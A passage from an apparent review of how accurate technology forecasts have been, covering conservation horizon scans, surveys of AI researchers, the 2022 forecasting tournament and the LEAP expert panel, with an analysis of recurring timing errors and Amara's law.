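The conservation panels don't give dates, so they never have to revise them, as the Horizon panels did when they moved the expected arrival of augmented reality back by 12 years. But this also makes delays harder to see. The organisers remove topics that earlier scans covered, unless there has been a marked change, so a disappointing technology doesn't reappear in later scans. This can hide a pattern, as it does with algae. The 2014 panel suggested seaweed as a source of fuel, the 2015 panel algae as a substitute for palm oil, and the 2025 panel seaweed as a source of rare earth metals. Ten years after the first two suggestions, the organisers describe the fuel as still a possibility and large-scale production of the oil as still distant.

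Some topics are almost impossible to prove wrong. The 2009 panel warned that melting ice could lead to more volcanic eruptions near the poles, but said their timing was unpredictable. If no eruption has occurred after ten years, a grader can say that the topic has not emerged, but not that the panel was wrong. The current scans look five to ten years ahead, which gives graders a rough deadline, but the panel doesn't say what would have to happen by then.

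The lack of a clear failure matters less when false alarms are cheap. Sutherland and Ockendon put the conservation scan's annual budget at £9,000, or £600 a topic, not counting the participants' time. Three topics that come to nothing are a small loss if another gives conservationists a few years' warning about something like biofuels. If every topic succeeded, the panel would probably be choosing ones that were too safe. A hospital that buys equipment and trains staff for a treatment that never arrives loses much more, so it needs probabilities and dates.

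Missed developments are the more serious test of a scan, but the ten-year review did not separately list what had become important in conservation since 2009. Scans can also miss the most important consequences of risks they correctly identify. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* reports that its 2020 predecessor had identified the risk of diseases passing from animals to people before the Covid-19 pandemic, but had not considered how a pandemic would affect conservation.

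## Expert forecasts of AI progress

Since 2016, experts forecasting AI have been too early in predicting when machines would master several games and household jobs, and much too late in predicting progress in mathematics, by about 25 years in the worst cases. Most of the evidence comes from surveys of AI researchers, a 2022 forecasting tournament, and a panel that has answered regular questionnaires since June 2025.

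### Three surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a US research project, and her colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Each time they emailed people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. Respondents answered once, without seeing anyone else's answers, so these were not Delphi surveys.

The main question was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Other respondents got a similar question about occupations. The table combines figures from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

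| Survey | Responses | Response rate | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The organisers fitted a curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The survey's forecast is the year when the average curve reaches 50%.

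In the 2023 survey, researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average person on the mailing list. Companies build the most capable AI systems, so the survey probably under-represented the people who knew most about what was coming. This may not have changed the results much, because most of the respondents' characteristics that Grace and colleagues checked had little effect on the forecasts. But respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years sooner than the others did.

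### Milestones and when they happened

The surveys also asked about narrower tasks, 32 in 2016 and 39 in 2023. Respondents estimated when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system to do it within a year if it chose to. Outsiders can't observe when a task becomes feasible, so the table gives the date of the first convincing public demonstration. Most tasks must have become feasible somewhat earlier.

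| Milestone | Survey | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2016 | 2019 | Not by February 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2016 | 2020 | July 2019, when a program called Pluribus beat top professionals |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players, seeing only the screen | 2016 | 2022 | Not strictly; AlphaStar reached the top 0.2% of players in 2019 with other data |
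| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 2016 | 2022 | Robots were still slower in August 2025 |
| Transcribe speech as well as a typical person | 2016 | 2024 | 2022 |
| Write simple, readable Python programs | 2016 | 2024 | 2021 |
| Beat professional testers at every Atari game | 2016 | 2025 | March 2020 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high marks | 2016 | 2026 | Late 2022 or early 2023 |
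| Write a *New York Times* best-seller | 2016 | 2049 | No known case |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2016 | 2050 | November 2025 |
| Build a website that handles payments, from scratch | 2023 | 2028 or earlier | 2025 |
| Write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference could accept | 2023 | 2042 | Arguably 2025 |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | September 2026 |

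The largest forecasting errors are in mathematics. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, on which the best student had scored 90. Ten months later OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours (*Why would you ruin your career?*, Live Science, September 2026).

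The survey required a solution "without more input from humans", and whether OpenAI's solution met that condition is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Even if Buckmaster is right, a forecast of 2050 now looks far too late.

The 2023 respondents also named existing occupations they thought would be among the last to be automated. They most often chose jobs in computing and mathematics, the fields where AI has since improved fastest. Some may have found it easier to see the difficulties in their own work than in other people's.

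Grace and colleagues reported that the 2016 respondents expected 20 of the 32 tasks to be feasible within ten years. That period ended in mid-2026, and by a rough count AI has achieved 13 of the 20. Five of the other seven involve games or robots: StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, laundry and assembling LEGO sets. The other two are running a telephone banking service as well as people and learning to translate speech from subtitled films. AI has also achieved at least three tasks that the respondents expected after 2026, including the Putnam competition.

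### Scoring the 2016 survey

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which reports a 2019 survey of a similar group, also reanalysed the 2016 answers. It combined respondents' curves differently, using the median of the numbers that describe each curve's shape. This moved the forecast for Atari games from 2025 to late 2033, and the one for a best-selling novel from 2049 to 2059. The Atari forecast was therefore either five or 13 years too late, depending on the method used to combine the curves.

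Zhang and colleagues calculated that the 2016 respondents had expected about four milestones to be reached by January 2022, and found that two had been. The difference could easily have been due to chance.

Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, scored the same survey as of February 2023. He judged that ten of the 32 milestones had happened, while the experts had expected about nine. He calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for the experts, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have received by answering 50% every time.

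To get this score, he rounded each forecast, usually down, to the nearest probability used in the survey. His table gives the following results.

| Probability given | Milestones | Happened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 25% |

The six successes in the last row, which include transcribing speech, writing Python code and answering open-ended questions, account for about 70% of the experts' total error. All four failures in the 50% row are games or laundry. The totals are close, ten against nine, because forecasts that were too optimistic about games and robots offset forecasts that were too pessimistic about language.

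The score is less impressive when compared with a forecast that gave all 32 milestones the same 28% chance (nine out of 32), which would have scored 0.22. The experts' knowledge of which tasks were easier barely improved their score, although Levermore's rounding may be part of the reason. Levermore used a weaker comparison, shuffling the experts' dates among the milestones, which scored 0.31.

The Brier score also depends on two doubtful judgements. Levermore marked the Atari milestone as not reached, but Zhang and colleagues had counted it as reached in 2020. He also marked the high-school essay milestone as not reached, three months after the release of ChatGPT. Changing both judgements would raise the score to 0.26, slightly worse than the score from answering 50% every time.

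### How the question changed the answer

In all three surveys, respondents gave much later dates for automating every occupation than for automating every task. The gap was about 70 years in 2023. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, but they suggest that thinking about particular jobs, such as surgery, may have made respondents more cautious.

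Forecasts also differed depending on whether the survey asked for a year or a probability. Half the respondents gave the year by which an event would have a 50% chance of happening, and the other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 or 40 years. In 2023 the first group's answers implied that machines would outperform people at every task in 17 years (roughly 2040), and the second group's implied 34 years (roughly 2057). The organisers didn't know which version was more accurate, so they averaged them to get the published date of 2047.

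The answers were inconsistent. In 2016, for example, people who gave years put a 50% chance on an AI writing a Top 40 song within ten years, while those who gave probabilities put it at 27.5%.

### How the dates moved

The forecast date for AI being able to do every task hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the next survey, 14 months later. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between those last two surveys. Forecasts for individual tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. The date for all tasks probably depends partly on how impressed people were with recent progress, since it is otherwise hard to explain why it changed so much more than the forecasts for individual tasks.

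Zhang and colleagues also asked some of the original respondents the 2016 questions again in 2019. The combined forecast from 49 people moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people this could be chance, but it suggests that the experts didn't see the early language models of 2018 and 2019 as a sign of faster progress.

Some of the 2022 forecasts were out of date almost immediately. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the EA Forum copy of Levermore's article, found that the 2022 experts still put several milestones about five years away. ChatGPT reached some of them within months, and the commenter thought at least one had clearly been reached before the survey.

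The 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys do not fit the common criticism that experts always put advanced AI about 20 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a persistent tendency to predict it 15 to 25 years ahead, and notes that the 2023 forecast of 2047 falls within that range. But the 2016 forecast was 45 years ahead and the 2022 forecast 38 years. The forecast date also moved earlier with each survey, whereas the dates for unchanged topics in Japan's surveys moved 6.3 years later in five years.

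### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a US non-profit whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters took part over four months. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate probability forecasts, and most earned that record in Tetlock's earlier tournaments on world politics. Over four stages, participants discussed the questions and could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

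By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the institute published the results (Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*). Both groups had greatly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened. MATH is a set of competition math problems, MMLU consists of exam questions in 57 subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

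| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The median superforecaster expected the olympiad gold in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. Treating the four outcomes as yes-or-no events gives a Brier score of 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters. Both are far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. But these four questions are a small part of the tournament, and a forecaster who underestimated AI progress in general would have got all four wrong.

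The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but across all 38 questions, the accuracy of superforecasters and of experts answering in their own fields was nearly identical. One reason is that the experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, which made them less accurate there. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. This suggests that the experts were more optimistic about technology in general, and happened to be closer to the truth on AI.

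Individual participants from both groups did worse than two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The participants' median forecast was much better than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change method, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The institute points out that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit simple methods.

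Extending past trends has worked for forecasting AI before. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) reports that in 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of chess programs since 1965 in their textbook and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion in 1997. Chess had a single, widely accepted rating, and the forecast covered only two years. Most of the tasks in the researcher surveys have no such measure.

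The institute also found no link between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks, so readers can't yet use the tournament's results to decide whose forecast for 2050 or 2100 to believe.

### Other scored forecasts

Forecasters in an earlier contest also underestimated AI progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, paid professional forecasters to predict benchmark scores. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they expected the best model to score 12.7% on the MATH benchmark by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely. The best model scored 50%.

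In a study published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biosecurity experts when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most said it would not happen before 2030, but AI had already done it in early 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

However, people who followed AI closely predicted some of its 2025 progress accurately and overestimated some of it. Around the start of that year, about 400 people answered a survey by the website AI Digest. Their median forecasts for year-end benchmark scores were close to the actual scores, and if anything slightly too high. The AI Futures Project, a research group that published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025, had expected even faster progress. When it graded its forecasts for 2025, it found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as it had predicted.

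Many people in these two groups probably expected rapid progress and chose to take part for that reason. Their forecasts also covered a year or less, which gives a trend less time to change. The forecasts show that people can overestimate AI progress, but they are weak evidence about how well a broader panel would forecast ten years ahead.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, scored his own forecasts for 2017, and the results show how much a forecaster's score depends on the choice of questions. He correctly gave a 95% chance that there would be no human-level AI by the end of that year, and called this forecast a "freebie". A forecaster who asks enough questions like this will have a good Brier score. Brundage also gave a 70% chance to "impressive transfer learning", meaning that a system would apply what it had learned on one task to another. He marked this forecast wrong after asking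 other experts, and noted that he hadn't specified it well enough.

### A standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to continue it for three years. The same people answer new questions about AI in regular rounds called waves. In the second wave, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public responded. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

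This panel is much broader than the group of conference authors surveyed by Grace and colleagues, and its members put more work into their answers. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the panel wrote more than 460,000 words explaining its answers (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025)). The median time for Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey was about 16 minutes. Because the same people answer repeatedly, the institute can also tell whether a forecast changed because people changed their minds or because new people joined.

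Most of LEAP's questions are about 2030 or later, and the institute has not yet produced an overall accuracy score for the panel. Events have already caught up with a few of its questions:

- **A Millennium Prize problem.** Between August and September 2025 the second wave estimated the chance that AI would solve one of these problems or give substantial help in solving it. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came about a year later.
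- **The length of tasks.** METR, a US organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the longest software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. In the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the best result was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May METR added a new Anthropic model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes.

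The task-length forecasts had nearly come true before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left. Several companies have released stronger models since, so the year-end figure will very probably be higher than the panel expected. The median expert's date for eight-hour tasks, 2030, also looks late.

Benchmarks make such questions easier to score, but they also change. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) argues that a forecast date means little unless the measurements are comparable over time and the forecast allows for changes in the measuring instrument. METR, for instance, has revised its set of tasks, so anyone scoring a forecast has to check which version it refers to.

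### The 2050 forecast

The eighth wave also asked when more than half of the LEAP panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. LEAP defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. These years assume that the forecast event happens before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Combining the experts' two answers gives even odds of it happening by the late 2050s. The experts also put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065, so the panel was very uncertain.

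The LEAP panel's date is later than the 2047 date in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, even though the survey's target was harder because it included physical work. The LEAP panel has more economists and policy researchers, but the difference in question wording may have mattered as much as the difference in who answered. In the tournament, superforecasters expected AI progress to come later than the experts did, but on LEAP they gave the earlier date.

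The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) gave a much earlier date for a narrower target. All its authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress. Earlier in the year, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had reported that the group's forecast dates had moved only slightly earlier. The 2027 forecast can be checked in about a year, much sooner than LEAP's.

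One LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and a critic on the EA Forum objected that respondents could not answer "none of these". The Forecasting Research Institute also reported the answers as the experts' probabilities for each scenario, although the question had asked how the panel would vote in 2030. It corrected the report after readers pointed this out (*Introducing LEAP*).

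A similar dispute arose in February 2026 over a wave on when AI would match superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment, the company that organises many superforecasters, complained that the institute's summary made them sound "bullish", while the full report was more cautious (Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026)). Readers who rely on a summary of such a panel can easily misunderstand what it forecast.

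### Use, revenue and jobs

Grace and colleagues told respondents in all their surveys to consider what AI could do, not whether anyone would use it. Far fewer forecasts of AI use than of AI capability have been scored, and the results are more mixed.

Forecasts of revenue, like those of capabilities, have been too low. In the AI Digest survey, respondents were about right on benchmarks, but the leading AI companies' combined annual revenue at the end of 2025 was almost double the median forecast.

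Experts overestimated how much AI would help programmers in a 2025 trial by METR, in which 16 experienced developers did some tasks with AI tools and some without. Economists had predicted that the tools would cut the time needed by 39%, and machine-learning experts had predicted 38%, but the developers took 19% longer with AI. The trial was small and tested the tools of early 2025, and METR later reported that developers were probably faster with newer ones. The experts may have been wrong mainly about how soon the benefit would come.

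There is even less evidence on jobs. The 2016 respondents expected AI to be able to run a telephone banking service as well as people by 2024. Worldwide call-centre employment was only 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, October 2026). The forecast may still have been right, because companies may be slow to replace staff with a system that works. But a call-centre manager who took it to mean that the jobs would go in 2024 would have been badly misled.

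The 2016 survey gave dates of 2027 for truck drivers and 2031 for retail salespeople, neither of which is due yet. Driverless trucks already make some deliveries in Texas, but people still drive almost all trucks. The truck forecast could soon count as correct if judged by capability, but far too early if judged by employment.

Some well-known job forecasts can't be scored. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated in 2013 that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two, but they did not say how many of those jobs employers would automate. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, December 2026), but that is weak evidence of whether the jobs could be automated. LEAP asks about hiring, company valuations and adoption as well as capabilities. Over the next few years, it should therefore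 provide the first large set of AI forecasts by one panel that graders can score separately for capability and for use.

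## The errors that recur and their likely causes

The scores in the table range from about 2% to 88%, but they can't be used to rank the panels because each grader defined success differently. The timing errors are easier to compare.

| Forecasts | Grader | What counted as right | Score | Timing error | Did the grader count missed technologies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Reports, 2004–2010 and 2011–2017 | Martin and colleagues; later researchers | Papers on the technology increased on time or slightly late | 37% and 41% of technologies | Mostly too early | No |
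| Gartner's emerging-technology charts, from 1995 | Mullany | Appeared early, then moved through the stages in order | About 2% | Not measured | Informally |
| Gartner's energy charts, 2003–2009 | Dedehayir and Steinert | Speed along the curve | 0.23 stages a year (Gartner's norm is 0.63 to 1) | Too early | No |
| Japan's surveys, 1971–1992 | Later expert panels | At least partial realisation after about 20 years | 64% to 71%, leaving out 1977, where the published figures conflict (full realisation: 10% to 28%) | Mostly too early | No |
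| RAND panels, 1964 | Mullins | Within 30% of the horizon | 16% or 18% | Far too early | No |
| Kahn and Wiener's list, 1967 | Albright's eight judges | Average rating of "okay" or better | About 45% | Too early | No |
| Technology forecasts from many documents | Fye and colleagues | Within 30% of the horizon | 38% up to ten years, 14% beyond | Even | No |
| Long-range forecasts from 16 documents | Mullins | Within 30% of the horizon | 33% to 36% | Even, among events that happened | No |
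| Mental health Delphi, 1981 | Parente and Anderson-Parente | Right about whether it would happen by 2011 | 72% | Not measured | No |
| Military forecasts for 2020 | Kott and Perconti, with ten Army scientists | A working system existed by 2020, with partial credit | 76% | Not measured | No |
| Conservation scan, 2009 | Nine reviewers, eight from the original panel | Moderate or widespread effect after ten years | 73% | No dates | No |
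| New cancer drugs, five years ahead | Douw and Vondeling | Specialists recognised the drugs that needed guidance | 63% | Not measured | Yes |
| US medical panels, 2001 | New panels with some original members | At least directionally correct after about 17 years | 88%, or 75% with missed innovations as errors | Too early on Alzheimer's disease | Yes |
| AI researchers, 2016 | Levermore | Brier score | 0.21 (answering 50% gives 0.25) | Early on games and robots, late on language and mathematics | No |
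| Tournament, four AI outcomes, 2022 | Forecasting Research Institute | Probability given to what happened | 24.6% for experts, 9.7% for superforecasters | Too late | No |

Every score above 60% comes from a rule that gave partial credit or asked only whether something would happen or matter at all.

### Premature timing

Most forecasts that gave a date were too early. This was true in education, energy, Japan's surveys and the American lists of the 1960s, but the size of the error varied widely. The forecast dates for topics repeated unchanged in two Japanese surveys five years apart slipped by 6.3 years, while RAND's panels predicted fusion power and weather control more than 30 years too early.

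Experts also expected some developments later than they came. Yokoo found that 20% to 30% of the topics Japan's experts had expected after the grading date had already come at least partly true by then. This is compatible with a general bias towards predicting dates that are too early, because when the uncertainty around a median date is wide, some topics will still come true before it.

The best evidence against a bias toward predicting events too early comes from Fye and colleagues, who found that forecasters predicted events too late about as often as too early. But a count like this leaves out events that have not happened yet, such as the fusion power that RAND forecast.

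### Repeated postponement

The clearest cases of postponement are augmented reality and games in the Horizon Reports and the prevention of cancer metastasis in Japan's forecasts. In the surveys of AI researchers, the predicted date for machines doing every task instead moved earlier, from 2061 to 2047, between 2016 and 2023. Gartner's charts and the conservation scans provide little evidence of postponement because their organisers often drop a topic after one appearance.

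Some apparent postponements are changes of target, so a grader has to compare the wording of topics as well as their dates. In Japan's surveys, the forecast date for a national emergency medical service moved from 1986 to 1990, 1997 and 2003, and a related topic in the 2010 survey had a date of 2021, a pattern much like the one for metastasis. According to Yokoo, however, Japan had by then achieved much of what the early surveys described. The 1971 topic was about getting patients to the right hospital quickly, the 1992 topic was about ambulances exchanging images and data with hospitals, and the 2010 topic was about adapting care to regional differences.

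### The fashion effect

The number of AI topics in Japan's surveys fell from 14 in 1992 to none in 2010, then rose to 44 in 2025. The oil crisis had a similar effect on the energy topics in the 1977 survey.

The evidence for the Horizon Reports is weaker. EdSurge links the craze for FarmVille, a farming game on Facebook, to the 2012 forecast that gamification would be a major force within three years. The timing fits, but in 2005, four years before FarmVille existed, the panels had already put educational games two to three years away. The craze may have renewed their confidence in an idea they already held.

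Panels that follow publicity sometimes choose topics that matter, as the schools panel did when it added AI in 2016, the year of AlphaGo's victory. Panels do more harm when they drop a topic as the headlines fade, as happened with AI in Japan.

The conservation scans largely avoid this error because they score well-known issues lower for novelty. As a result, they may leave out issues that are both well known and important.

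### Missed technologies

Graders looked for missed technologies in only three of the 15 cases, and Mullany did so without a fixed list. They found some in all three. Specialists missed 37% of the cancer drugs that needed guidance, the medical panels missed three innovations, and Gartner was late to most of the important technologies of its period.

Nobody can calculate a general rate from this, but a high score in the other 12 cases is not evidence that the panel foresaw what happened. The military forecasts scored 76% but omitted irregular fighters using shop-bought drones. In the surveys of AI researchers, the organisers wrote the list of tasks, so they were responsible for any omissions.

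### Partial credit for vague statements

In Japan, graders marked 58% of the 1992 topics as partly realised. One of them was that space tourism around the earth would be available by 2016. Partial credit seems reasonable there, since seven paying customers had flown to the International Space Station by the end of 2009. Another topic was practical technology for producing rain during droughts by 2015. It also earned partial credit in 2009, although Americans had been seeding clouds since 1946, 46 years before the experts made the forecast.

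Japan's lists became harder to grade. According to the Institute for Future Engineering, the hardest topics to grade, those about understanding something or about its widespread use, rose from 20% of the list in 1971 to 33% in 1992.

Partial credit also hides timing errors, because a topic that has only partly happened has no arrival date to compare with the forecast. The AI benchmark questions are the main exception. There is little room to dispute whether a system scored 50% on a fixed test, though there can be plenty of disagreement about what the score means.

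### Early on adoption, late on AI

A forecast about capability comes true when one laboratory succeeds once. Adoption also needs a product, a price that buyers will accept, people who know how to use it and often new rules. If each of these four had an independent 50% chance of being ready by 2030, the chance that all four would be ready is about 6%. A panel that bases its forecast on how long a typical step takes will choose a date that is much too early for the whole process.

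Some experts allow for the time between a technology being established and its general use. In 2010 Japan's experts expected cheap, efficient thin-film solar cells to be established by 2019 but in general use only by 2027. For drugs that prevent metastasis, the gap was nine years. A reader who mistakes the earlier date for the date of adoption adds eight or nine years to the experts' own error.

The forecasts that put AI milestones too late probably have a different cause. Companies increased spending and computing power much faster than most forecasters had assumed, and a single general method, the large language model, reached many milestones at once. Anyone who underestimated that method was wrong about essays, programming, exams and mathematics together, so dozens of late forecasts may amount to one or two independent errors.

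The contrast between adoption and capability also has exceptions on both sides:

- RAND's fusion power and its machine with a high IQ score were forecasts of capability, and they were decades too early. So were some of the 2016 forecasts about games and robots, by a few years.
- Companies adopted the internet in the 1990s much faster than forecasters expected. The leading AI companies' revenue in 2025, which depends on adoption, was almost double the median forecast.

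The internet and AI chatbots both spread quickly over equipment that many people already owned, so several of the usual steps were missing. A forecaster would probably learn more from counting the remaining steps and asking whether progress is speeding up than from the label "adoption" or "capability".

### Amara's law

A popular saying by Roy Amara, president of the Institute for the Future, seems to cover both kinds of error. He said that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates the remark to 1978, but Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, says the occasion is unclear and may have been in the 1960s. The computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider quoted a similar maxim in 1965, in which the short run was one year and the long run was five or ten.

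Licklider's version is easier to check because it has numbers. Without them, a reader can make almost any history fit the law by choosing where the short run ends. The test below is also indirect, because the law is about the size of effects and most of the graders checked only whether and when something arrived.

| | Fits the law | Does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Short run too optimistic | MOOCs in 2013; most Gartner dates; AI's effect on programmers' speed in early 2025 | The 2021 forecast for the MATH benchmark, 12.7% against an actual 50% a year later |
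| Long run too pessimistic | The Putnam competition, forecast for 2050 and reached in 2025; electronics since the 1960s | Fusion power, people on Mars, human hibernation, augmented reality in education |

The claim about the short run holds up fairly well outside AI, but the claim about the long run holds up poorly because the longest forecasts in the old lists are among the most overoptimistic. RAND's experts were about right on the Moon landing, which was a few years away, but decades too optimistic about a base there.

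Amara's law says that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. It probably seems more accurate than it is because people remember it when they think of successes such as computers and the internet, rather than failures such as mining with nuclear explosives. *The Economist* estimated that six in ten technologies that slump after their first disappointment never recover, and people overestimated the long-run effects of those technologies too.

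Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) gives two reasons why people overestimate a technology's short-run impact and underestimate its long-run impact: excited people forget the mundane obstacles that delay the impact, and they overlook how consequences compound. To illustrate the second reason with invented numbers, suppose one unit of a technology is in use today and its use doubles every year, while an enthusiast expects it to grow by 20 units a year. The enthusiast expects 21 units after one year and 201 after ten, but the actual numbers are 2 and 1,024. The forecast is too high through the seventh year and too low from the eighth.

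So the law can describe technologies that keep compounding, as computing did, but readers of an outlook need to know which technologies those will be, and the law doesn't help them decide that.

### Are specialists too optimistic?

Two studies of how expertise affects forecasts seem to disagree. Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, used national Delphi surveys from Germany (1993) and Austria (1998), in which respondents rated their own knowledge of each topic. The more they claimed to know, the more optimistic they were. The effect was stronger among top-rated experts in business than among those in universities or government. It was also stronger for organisational innovations and for the least pioneering ones, where the main difficulty is often getting people to change what they do. Tichy attributes the optimism to experts' involvement in their fields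 and their tendency to underestimate how hard it is to realise and spread a technology.

Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology*. They analysed Japan's 1992 survey, whose respondents included people with less expertise, and concluded that expert-only groups would make the survey more reliable. Tichy recommends mixing experts who have different levels of expertise, kinds of knowledge and employers.

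Specialists can agree with each other more closely than generalists do and still be less accurate, because consistent answers may be biased. For example, three specialists might predict that an event will happen in 2009, 2010 and 2011, while three generalists predict 2005, 2018 and 2030. If it happens in 2019, the specialists' median is off by nine years and the generalists' by one.

Neither study could compare many forecasts with events. Hardly any of the 1992 topics had reached their forecast dates by 1997, and most of the dates Tichy studied were still in the future in 2002. He therefore inferred an "optimism bias" by comparing experts with each other, so the optimists could have been right. Later grading makes that unlikely for the German survey, which reused the topics of Japan's 1992 survey. Only 10% of those topics had fully happened after nearly 20 years, so the respondents who gave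 the earliest dates were probably the least accurate.

The 2022 tournament compared experts' forecasts with what happened. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters, which fits Tichy's finding, and this made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Expertise seems to make forecasts more optimistic, but whether that improves accuracy depends on the field.

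### Second rounds and hidden minorities

In Japan's tenth Delphi survey, the second round changed the median forecast date for about a fifth of the topics, usually making it two or three years later, according to Yokoo and Koshiba's *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*. The changes were most common for distant dates and for topics about use in society, where the first answers may have been too hopeful. Group pressure could in principle make dates too early if enthusiasts set the tone, but these results are evidence against blaming the second round for premature timing. A correction of two or three years is still too small to remove the error.

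The second round also had a drawback, because the range of answers narrowed to around five years for about half of the topics. NISTEP had based the survey's main analysis on the first-round answers because it wanted a wide range of opinions.

The narrowing matters because minorities often know something, as the 1971 experts who answered "never" did.

Leaving out experts who answer "never" can also make the median date too early. For example, if seven experts expect an event in 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 20 and 25 years and three say never, the median of the seven is 12 years. Counting the three as later than everyone else moves the median to 17.5 years, halfway between 15 and 20. This can't explain every early date, because the RAND study included "never" in its quartiles and was still decades out.

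### Cost, demand and institutions

Critics often say that outlooks are too early because adoption depends on prices, rules and habits. The closest thing to a test of this explanation is the list of reasons Japan's graders gave for failed forecasts, and most of those reasons were technical. Exceptions included free-electron lasers for medicine, due in 2007, which failed because of cost, and organ transplants at rates close to those of Europe and the United States, due in 2001, which failed for social reasons.

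This evidence supports the institutional explanation less strongly than its popularity suggests. However, the graders usually counted topics that stalled halfway to widespread use as partial successes, so they gave no reason why those topics stalled.

Yokoo also noticed that the experts had originally tended to give lower importance ratings to the topics that later failed for lack of demand. They seem to have had some idea that few people wanted these things, but they predicted dates for them anyway.

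### Selection

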